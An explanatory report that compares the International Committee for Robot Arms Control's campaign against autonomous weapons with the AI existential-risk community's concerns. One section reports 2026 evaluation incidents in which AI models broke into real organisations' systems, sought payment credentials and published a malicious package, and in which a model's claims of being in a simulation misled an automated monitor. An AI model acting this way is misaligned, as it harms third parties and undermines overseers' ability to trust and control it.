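# The International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the AI existential-risk community: where they agree and disagree

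## What is ICRAC, and how does its concern differ from the fear of superintelligence?

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a non-governmental organisation of scholars and other experts who want a treaty against autonomous weapons. These weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Four academics founded ICRAC in Sheffield, England, in September 2009. It now lists just under forty members, including computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and specialists in international security. ICRAC is separate from the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which also wants rules on these weapons.

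In the same years, another community formed around the fear that advanced AI could escape human control and destroy or disempower humanity. Outsiders have confused the two concerns from the start. When ICRAC was founded, a Popular Science article, now in ICRAC's press archive, remarked that the human characters in *Terminator* would probably approve.

### From Sheffield to the United Nations

The founders were Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield; Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund; Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York; and Robert Sparrow, an ethicist at Monash University in Australia. In *Armed military robots*, Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recall that they had read each other's papers and found that they shared a worry about military plans for armed unmanned systems. Autonomous weapons had appeared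 in the planning documents of all the US forces since the early 2000s, but governments had not yet discussed them with one another.

The founders' first request was modest. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement*, they asked states to start talking about arms control for military robots, and proposed five subjects:

- Armed robots could lower the threshold of armed conflict. A government that puts none of its own soldiers in danger may find it easier to start a fight.
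- States should consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems altogether, since no machine should make the decision to kill a person.
- Remotely controlled systems, which keep a "man in the loop", need limits on their range, on the weapons they carry and on deployments that threaten other states.
- Unmanned systems should not carry nuclear weapons. On a literal reading this would cover ballistic missiles that already exist, and ICRAC later narrowed the wording to "new kinds" of delivery system.
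- States should prohibit robot weapons in space.

Of the five subjects, only the proposed ban on autonomous systems concerns who decides to kill. The other four would matter even if a human pilot controlled every drone.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots grew out of contacts between ICRAC and older disarmament groups. Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36, who had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, approached ICRAC early on. Human Rights Watch followed in February 2012. That October the three organisations met the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash in New York and agreed to form a coalition for a treaty. Altmann and colleagues write that Human Rights Watch published a report against "killer robots" that November, and that the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons three days later. The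 campaign formally launched at the UK Parliament in April 2013. By 2025 the coalition had more than 270 member organisations in 70 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*.

In November 2013 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. When ICRAC welcomed the decision, it noted that one of those protocols had pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. Delegates from 87 countries attended the first meeting in May 2014, where Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. After the meeting, Sharkey (2014) wrote for ICRAC, in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, that the first part of its founding mission was complete.

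Two months later the members replaced the call for discussion with a call for a treaty. In the new text, published in *ICRAC's new mission statement* (Sauer, 2014), they demanded a legally binding prohibition on developing, testing, producing and using autonomous weapons "in all circumstances". This wording rules out exceptions, even for a weapon that attacks only tanks in an empty desert. On remotely controlled systems, nuclear delivery and space weapons, ICRAC still asked only for talks.

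### What ICRAC told the General Assembly in 2025

In May 2025 the UN General Assembly held two days of informal consultations on autonomous weapons, where Asaro, by then ICRAC's chair, delivered two statements. Both drew on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants. Its proportionality rule forbids attacks whose expected civilian losses are excessive compared with the military advantage.

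ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) begins its case against machine killing with the rule of proportionality. An officer applying this rule must weigh human lives, homes and a natural environment against a military objective. None of these has a natural numerical value, so any numbers a programmer assigns to them are arbitrary. Training an algorithm to learn the numbers from data is worse, in ICRAC's view, because then no person has taken responsibility for them. ICRAC concludes that the judgement needs a moral agent, and that a computer is not one, however sophisticated it appears. It applies the same reasoning to weapons that target people. Such a weapon needs a target profile, which is a digital description of whom to attack. Whoever approves the profile authorises the deaths of everyone who will match it, before anybody has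 looked at them.

ICRAC also made a concession in the statement by working within the Red Cross's "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Machines could still select targets that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, under human supervision. This is less than ICRAC demanded in 2014, and much closer to what many governments might sign.

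Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a machine without fear or anger might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier does. ICRAC answered this argument in its *Memorandum for delegates at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). Even if machines came to obey the law better than people, it argued, leaving life-and-death decisions to them would deny the dignity of those they kill, lift the moral burden from soldiers, and remove the compassion that sometimes stops a person from firing when the law allows it. Casualty figures could settle the question for someone who counts only the dead, but not for someone who thinks it matters who decides on a death.

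In the other statement, ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), Asaro told delegates that nobody yet has adequate methods for verifying AI systems in weapons, and that such methods may be impossible. Good data is scarce in a war zone. AI systems need frequent updates, and each substantial update can break something that worked before, so testing has to start again. Generative AI produces false output that is hard to tell from accurate output. Asaro also warned of uncontrolled escalation at machine speed. Unlike the moral points, these are expert judgements given without test results, and better engineering could in principle address some of them.

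ICRAC's concern also extends to systems that only advise. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025), sent a month before the consultations, discussed software that proposes targets for a human to approve. It cited Human Rights Watch research on Israeli operations in Gaza, where such tools rely on systematic surveillance of all Palestinian residents. These tools are not autonomous weapons by the usual definition, because a person approves each target. ICRAC argued that this approval means nothing when software proposes targets faster than anyone can check them. As campaigners use the term, human control requires a person who understands the situation to decide on each use of force.

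### The fear of superintelligence

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The existential-risk community consists of the researchers, institutes and funders who work to reduce such risks. This report covers those who worry mainly about AI systems far more capable than any weapon would require. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses humans at most kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

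The central technical worry is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the goals it acquires may differ from the ones they had in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of what could follow in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that high intelligence can go together with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off. Engineers can correct a weak system that has the wrong goals, but a superintelligent one could foresee the correction and prevent it. It could harm people without hating them, because they were in its way or because it had a use for the matter they are made of.

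Critics can reject the argument at any of several steps. AI may not get that far, it may not have stable goals of its own, or engineers may catch the faults in time. People inside the community disagree widely about the odds, and some worry at least as much about human misuse, such as an engineered pandemic or a small group using AI to seize power. Still, the fear has long since spread beyond academic philosophy. In 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

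### Comparing the two concerns

| | ICRAC | Existential-risk community |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm | Governments and armed forces that hand decisions about killing to machines | An AI system with goals its makers did not intend, or people who misuse a very powerful system |
| Who suffers | Civilians and soldiers in war, and whole regions if a conflict spreads | All of humanity, including future generations |
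| How capable the machine must be | A sensor, a simple program and an explosive are enough | About human level or well above it, across most fields |
| What counts as evidence | Current wars, military plans, the law of armed conflict, moral argument | Theoretical argument, the pace of AI progress, misbehaviour by current models in tests |
| Remedy | A binding treaty that secures human control over the use of force | Alignment research, safety testing, limits or a halt on the most powerful systems |
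| Forum | The CCW and the UN General Assembly | AI companies, research institutes, national legislatures, international AI summits |

The two concerns differ most in how capable a machine must be to pose the danger. In its 2017 memorandum, ICRAC asked delegates to imagine a swarm of hobby drones, each with a heat sensor and a small charge, programmed to attack anything that gives off body heat. Such a swarm would be an autonomous weapon with hardly any intelligence. The same memorandum dismisses "super intelligence", mentioning it only as one of the ideas that the term AI tends to evoke, which fits Sharkey's own scepticism. A superintelligence could be dangerous even if it had no weapon to begin with. The two concerns share supporters more than doctrine. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk from AI, also campaigns against autonomous weapons,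 as does the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

In 2009 ICRAC's founders wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons before they were developed. The weapons were still "hypothetical", as Altmann and colleagues put it four years later. The founders were also already writing about nuclear weapons, weapons in space and international peace. The common shorthand that calls autonomous weapons the near-term problem and superintelligence the long-term one therefore fits ICRAC's beginnings badly.

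A statement from ICRAC's first large workshop, held in Berlin in autumn 2010, goes further. The participants who endorsed it held that the "long-term risks" of these weapons outweigh any short-term benefits. They also wrote of an often foretold nightmare in which humans surrender control over the conduct of war to "an armed, autonomous technology". The statement passed by majority vote amid open disagreement, so it does not bind ICRAC as a body. But ICRAC publishes it with the list of endorsers, which includes all four founders.

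The passage comes close to the language of existential risk, but in the Berlin text people give up control step by step because speed brings military advantage, whereas in Bostrom's argument the machine keeps control from them. The shorthand describes ICRAC's later work somewhat better, since the 2025 statements focus on targeting in current wars. Even there, one member was looking at harms that had mostly not happened yet. Bolton (2025), in *Statement on Security in Open informal consultations at UN GA*, acknowledged that autonomous weapons had few victims so far, but asked who would deal with the pollution if one sank a ship and how injured civilians would get medical care and rehabilitation.

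### The treaty talks after November 2026

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. The parties set up a formal expert group in December 2016, and it first met in November 2017. By then, 22 countries had called for a ban, according to Lawfare. Support for binding rules of some kind has since grown to around 100 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026, which made the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva that November the obvious occasion to start them.

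Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin. The states instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed a binding instrument, and Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

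The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, but campaigners saw it as a delay. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Three days after the conference closed, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called for human control over weapons in a UN Security Council debate on technological change (ICRC, 2026). Max Tegmark, the founder of FLI, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talk while the weapons "enable atrocities".

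Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Campaigners secured the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions that way, without the largest military powers. Australia, speaking for a group of states at the 2025 consultations, argued that leaving the CCW would be a step backwards, because its expert group has the military and legal knowledge and offers the best chance of rules that every state accepts. Events in Geneva weaken the second half of that argument, since the consensus rule has failed to produce such rules. But a treaty made outside the CCW would probably leave out the United States, Russia and Israel, whose weapons are among those it would most need to cover.

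## Why did Noel Sharkey deny that AI threatens human existence, and did others at ICRAC agree?

Noel Sharkey once believed in the larger promises of artificial intelligence, but by 2009, after some thirty years in the field, he no longer did. Around the time he helped to found ICRAC, he described AI as a science of illusion in an interview with New Scientist. He argued, in remarks that Futurismic's *The dangerous dream of artificial intelligence* quotes at length, that people readily see life in things that move and speak. Robot makers exploit this habit, as builders of automata have done since Hero of Alexandria in the first century. A robot can recognise an emotion and make a sympathetic face without feeling anything, and a program can find a fitting reply in a database without understanding the conversation. Sharkey did not object to creating this illusion, but he wanted his colleagues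 to admit that they were doing so.

He also doubted that intelligence is a kind of computation, the assumption behind forecasts of superintelligence. He called such forecasts "fairy tales" (Wieland, 2015, *Robots will not take over the world*). Sharkey said the mind might be computational, or it might be a physical system that no computer can recreate. He worried that people would believe the fairy tale and hand over wars, policing and the care of the vulnerable to machines with no possibility of empathy or understanding.

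This was a common view among AI researchers at the time. In August 2009, a panel of the main American society for AI researchers suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Hibbard (2010) expressed annoyance at this suggestion in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*.

Readers close to the existential-risk community were unimpressed by the interview. They asked why, if the mind is a physical system, engineers could not build another one that does the same work. One reader compared Sharkey's reasoning with the arguments of 1903 that people would never fly in heavier-than-air machines. Another partly defended him, arguing that philosophers have no agreed test for whether a physical system carries out a particular computation, so nobody could be certain that a program had reproduced a particular brain.

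That defence does not help Sharkey much, because a machine could be dangerous without reproducing a brain. Bostrom's argument requires a system that plans and acts well enough to defeat the people trying to stop it, whether or not it feels or understands anything. Sharkey gave good reasons to think that machines lack empathy, but a lack of empathy would not make a very capable machine any safer.

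### The same doubt applied to weapons

In Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), Sharkey connected his scepticism to his campaign. He had learned of armed robots in early 2007 and then spent six months reading US Air Force plans. He feared that people would give "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, a danger he thought had already arrived. Robots could not tell civilians from soldiers, and no software could judge whether an attack was proportionate. He did not expect super-intelligent, "Terminator-style" robots to take over the world. Military planners had taken their idea of AI from science fiction, he said, and he warned against mistaking progress in speech perception and face recognition for true intelligence.

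So Sharkey's low opinion of AI made him less afraid of a robot uprising and more afraid of robot soldiers. The fact that robots could not do a soldier's job in 2009 was enough reason to oppose arming them then, but ruling out superintelligence requires a reason why no machine will ever reach it. Sharkey's view that intelligence may or may not be computational does not provide one.

Sharkey's argument that autonomous weapons cannot reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers would also lose its force if software learned to tell them apart, which is why Stuart Russell objects to relying on targeting errors. ICRAC's argument from human dignity does not depend on such errors.

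### "No existential threat"

Sharkey was more categorical in May 2023, when he responded to the one-sentence statement on extinction. He said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that AI posed many dangers, but that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one". He blamed the risks mostly on the "natural stupidity of believing the hype". Research had already shown that AI systems used in policing, justice, job interviews and airport surveillance were inaccurate and prejudiced against women, people of colour and people with disabilities. He argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from these problems.

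Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of information technology at Gresham College, took the opposite view in the same collection of comments. He knew of no compelling reason why a computer could not do anything a human brain can do, so he asked readers to imagine a large number of superintelligent aliens with access to the internet. They might, for example, design a succession of deadly viruses and find a way to have them made. Thomas thought it prudent to treat them as a threat to our existence unless we can prove that they could not eliminate humanity. Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at the University of Bath, put the burden of proof on the signatories, who had not described a single scenario in which AI kills eight billion people.

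Thomas sets the bar too low, since hardly anything can be proved impossible. ICRAC's co-founder Robert Sparrow makes this point in a footnote to *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), joking that nobody worries about being displaced by genetically modified, super-intelligent tapirs, although they look no more impossible than super-intelligent AI. But several large companies are trying to build superintelligence, and nobody is trying to create such tapirs. That is a reason to examine the AI scenario more closely, even if Cristianini is right that its defenders should spell it out.

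### The test incidents of 2026

Sharkey was speaking in 2023, when AI systems were much weaker than in late 2026, and some of the evidence he said was missing has since appeared. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, and in September it published an assessment of how the models had behaved.

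All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to register the address. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database. Each run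 in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

This is hard to call an illusion, because the model overcame a series of practical obstacles and got into a real company's data, whether or not it understood anything.

Sharkey's warning about taking machines at their word holds up better. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and in July Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its behavior. It stopped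 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". One type of automated monitor would have missed the incident because the model's claims about being in a simulation persuaded the monitor too.

The incidents are evidence that a capable system can do serious harm its makers did not intend while pursuing an ordinary task. The search for money also resembles, on a very small scale, the gathering of resources that Bostrom warned about. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. One model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, although it carried on in most of the reruns. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. The extinction argument depends on a machine resisting its makers to protect its own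 aims, and nothing in the incidents amounts to that.

People also made mistakes that Sharkey would recognise. Anthropic had intentionally removed the models' usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests, but none of the prompts listed the systems that were off limits, and nobody noticed the open connection. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents. These mistakes do not entirely excuse the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

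Newer models do better but are still not safe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the later models also described the test as a simulation, this time correctly.

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), experts rejected a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the singularity had begun, saying that AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. That is a fair answer to Altman, but the models in Anthropic's tests broke into real companies without either ability. Sharkey's flat statement that there is no evidence of an existential threat has become difficult to defend. The narrower claim that nobody has observed an AI system trying to take power from humanity for its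 own ends is consistent with Anthropic's findings.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Sharkey's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased software needs to be tested separately, because it could be right or wrong whether or not the risk of extinction is real. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, suggested to the Science Media Centre that when people speak of AI itself as the danger, they stop asking who built a system and who should answer for what it does. She suspected that this suits technology companies.

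Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, looked for the effect in the general public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times. Participants then rated statements about what AI might cause. The later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

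The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third.

One result favours Sharkey. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce the effect, and its estimate was slightly positive but indistinguishable from zero. Its participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

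A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further than the study supports when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That caution is justified because participants only saw a few headlines and could rate both kinds of danger highly without giving anything up. But a legislature with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. A review of research on how people humanise AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle whether the two concerns compete for funding, expertise and regulation.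 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for putting present harms first because researchers have limited resources.

The evidence about institutions is patchy and comes mostly from 2023, the year when extinction became a mainstream topic. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits Sharkey's complaint better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the extinction debate, but it does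 rule out a sudden collapse of interest in present harms.

The claim of distraction looks weak for autonomous weapons in particular, because the consensus rule and the opposition of a few military powers are enough to explain the deadlock in Geneva. Calling concern about extinction a "distraction" also assumes much of what is in dispute. Whether the danger deserves any attention depends on whether AI could kill everyone, and counting headlines and grants cannot settle that.

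### Sparrow's objection to friendly AI

Robert Sparrow was less certain than Sharkey. He writes that he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence will come, because there are such clever people on both sides. In a 2023 paper he considers what would follow if it did, and his conclusion is bleaker than that of many people who fear superintelligence.

Sparrow observes that most of them want to make sure that a superintelligent machine is friendly. He thinks that even complete success would be a disaster. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that freedom requires more than being left alone. In Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people see them.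 A dog whose kind owner lets it run all over the house is still a pet, because the owner can shut the door at any time.

Sparrow then considers three ways a friendly machine might avoid being a master, and rejects each. If it interfered only for our good, it would be like a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator. If it asked us what we want and carried out our decisions, it would be acting as a government does. But a government's citizens are free only because they can ultimately overthrow it, and the literature on superintelligence assumes that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent machine. If its designers guaranteed that it would never want to harm us, it would still have the power to harm us, and on Pettit's account that power is enough to make it a master.

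The remaining possibility is a machine designed to be incapable of wanting to act against humanity. Sparrow doubts that engineers could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would count as a genuine agent. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of our interests. He concludes that "worrying about how to create 'friendly' AI is a distraction". Sharkey used the same word to argue that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. Sparrow means that trying to design a friendly superintelligence distracts from the question of whether to do the research at all, and he argues that anyone who believes in the risk has strong reason to stop.

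Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to a perfectly good God, who would have the power to interfere in our choices and whom we could neither control nor overthrow. By Sparrow's reasoning, we should hope that God does not exist, which many people, including some atheists, would find strange.

Luck's own solution is that we should want "optimal" freedom, limited only by a power that interferes when it is right to do so, rather than as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. A machine that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen, and Luck thinks a future with a machine that could and would stop it is plainly better. Parents dominate their children in a similar way, and most of us accept it.

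The reply shows that domination is not always the worst outcome. It is much less useful to someone deciding whether to build the machine, because they would have to know in advance that it would interfere only for the right reasons. Luck admits that he is not particularly confident of this. Sparrow's practical conclusion therefore still holds, but it now depends on the fact that we don't know what the machine would do, as well as on the value of freedom.

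Part of the existential-risk community has since moved closer to Sparrow's position. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities signed, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The prohibition would last until the technology was reliably safe and controllable and had public support. Sparrow could accept a machine that people were really able to control, but he doubts that they could ever control a superintelligence.

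### Gubrud and "artificial general intelligence"

The physicist Mark Gubrud, who has also written for ICRAC, took seriously both the "dumb" armed machines that worried Sharkey and the intelligent ones that Sharkey dismissed as fantasy. He expected armed forces to want the intelligent ones too. Gubrud came to the subject through arms control. In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, he warned of an arms race in new technologies and used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", several years before AI researchers made it popular. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. He later argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, and in 2013 he and Jürgen Altmann wrote an ICRAC working paper on how states could verify one.

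## How did Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute connect the two causes?

In February 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and asked him to support a new campaign against killer robots. Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI and had worked for more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty. The email puzzled him. In it, Human Rights Watch warned that a robot might shoot children playing with toy guns and that robots have no compassion to hold them back. In his 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls suggesting that computer scientists start with a professional code of conduct, including a rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill humans.

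Two years later he addressed the CCW meeting in Geneva as an AI expert. The delegates were confused about what "autonomy" meant, so he explained it using a chess program. The programmer writes and starts it but does not choose its moves. The program soon reaches positions nobody has seen before and works out for itself which pieces to take. An autonomous weapon decides in the same sense, using images from its camera after launch, and it does not need self-awareness to do so.

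At the time, campaigners including Human Rights Watch said such weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, but Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Software in self-driving cars could already track people on video, and quadcopters could fly in formation through narrow windows. Russell thought a weapon would be easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, while armed forces would accept a weapon that works 80% of the time. An attacker could send three to improve the odds, and if their failures were independent, all three would fail less than 1% of the time.

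### A weapon that needs no operators

Russell doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrusted each other's morals, so he looked for an argument that appealed to their self-interest. He started with the number of people a weapon needs. In the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), he pointed out that an army that buys a million Kalashnikovs also has to find, feed and move a million soldiers to fire them. Autonomous weapons don't need individual supervision, so a buyer who can afford a hundred thousand of them can use them all at once with hardly any extra staff. Computer scientists call this scalability, and it lets Google answer billions of queries a day by adding computers rather than people.

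A weapon without a crew can also be very small. Russell described a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. Factories could eventually make such devices very cheaply, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Together they would carry three tonnes of explosive, less than a heavy bomber can drop, but each charge would go off next to a person. Russell concluded that autonomy would lead to cheap weapons of mass destruction, which one person could launch by typing a command.

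Russell thought that autonomous weapons might matter even more for security than other weapons of mass destruction. A swarm could kill all the males in a city between the ages of 12 and 60, or only the members of one ethnic group, and leave the buildings intact. An attacker with drones could also go from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing a line as obvious as the start of a nuclear war.

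The first step of this argument follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon. The rest is a forecast, and Russell calls the container scenario speculative. Even without operators, somebody would have to build the devices, charge their batteries and bring them within range of their targets.

Russell hoped that the American and British governments would recognise the argument, since they had accepted it before. In 1966 American scientists warned President Johnson that biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination. President Nixon renounced them three years later, and Britain helped start treaty negotiations. But Russell's speech in Geneva made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela and unpopular with the Americans and the British, who he suspects wanted to keep their military lead.

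### Why he gave up arguing from accidents

Russell came to regard the campaign's early stress on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake". He explained part of the problem in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). As the technology improves, weapons should hit fewer civilians by accident, and their defenders can say that armed forces have a duty to use them. Each advance in computer vision therefore weakens Sharkey's argument that robots cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, but strengthens Russell's, because it makes a swarm more reliable and better at finding the people its owner wants dead.

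He also objected that people debating accuracy assume armed forces will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. If more governments and armed groups use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even though each weapon is more accurate. He cites a UN report on Libya as an example of what has already gone wrong. As he reads it, Turkish-made Kargu drones autonomously hunted fighters there in 2020, and the alleged wrong was a deliberate attack on men in full retreat.

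Kallenborn, a specialist in unconventional weapons who took part in the same discussion, gave a reason to keep the argument from error. Even a very low error rate matters in a large swarm, because if 1% of 10,000 drones chose the wrong target, there would be 100 wrongful attacks. Drones in a true swarm also share information, so one drone's mistake could spread to all the others. Accidents and mass destruction are therefore more closely connected than Russell's criticism of the campaign suggests.

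ICRAC could make both arguments. Its objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person applies to one accurate drone as much as to a million. But its co-founder Peter Asaro quickly began to use the language of mass destruction too. In August 2015, in the week of the seventieth anniversary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he published *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an article about an open letter that Russell had just helped to launch.

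### The open letter and *Slaughterbots*

Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, announced that letter at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control. FLI helped organise it, and Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers at the launch. Russell later counted 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people among the signatories. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, both known for their warnings about superintelligence, signed it, as did Noam Chomsky and Daniel Dennett.

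Press coverage still came with pictures of the Terminator. Russell thought these were damaging because they made the weapons look like science fiction and suggested that the danger was a machine that becomes conscious and hates people. In 2017 he made a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with a digital effects company and money from FLI. In one storyline, the head of an arms company shows off a tiny quadcopter to an audience. In the other, unknown attackers use such devices to kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. FLI worries about AI escaping human control, but the machines in the film it funded do exactly what they are told.

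The film premiered at the CCW in November 2017 and soon had millions of views. Many of Russell's colleagues thought its sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, did not dispute the engineering. He is a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda and "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), a commentary by an opponent of a ban, quotes the four assumptions he rejected: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction,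 that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. Scharre said that chicken wire would stop the drones in the film.

Russell and FLI's Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn replied point by point. Scharre answered them in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), writing that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible. They disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react, which is harder to settle because no experiment can test it.

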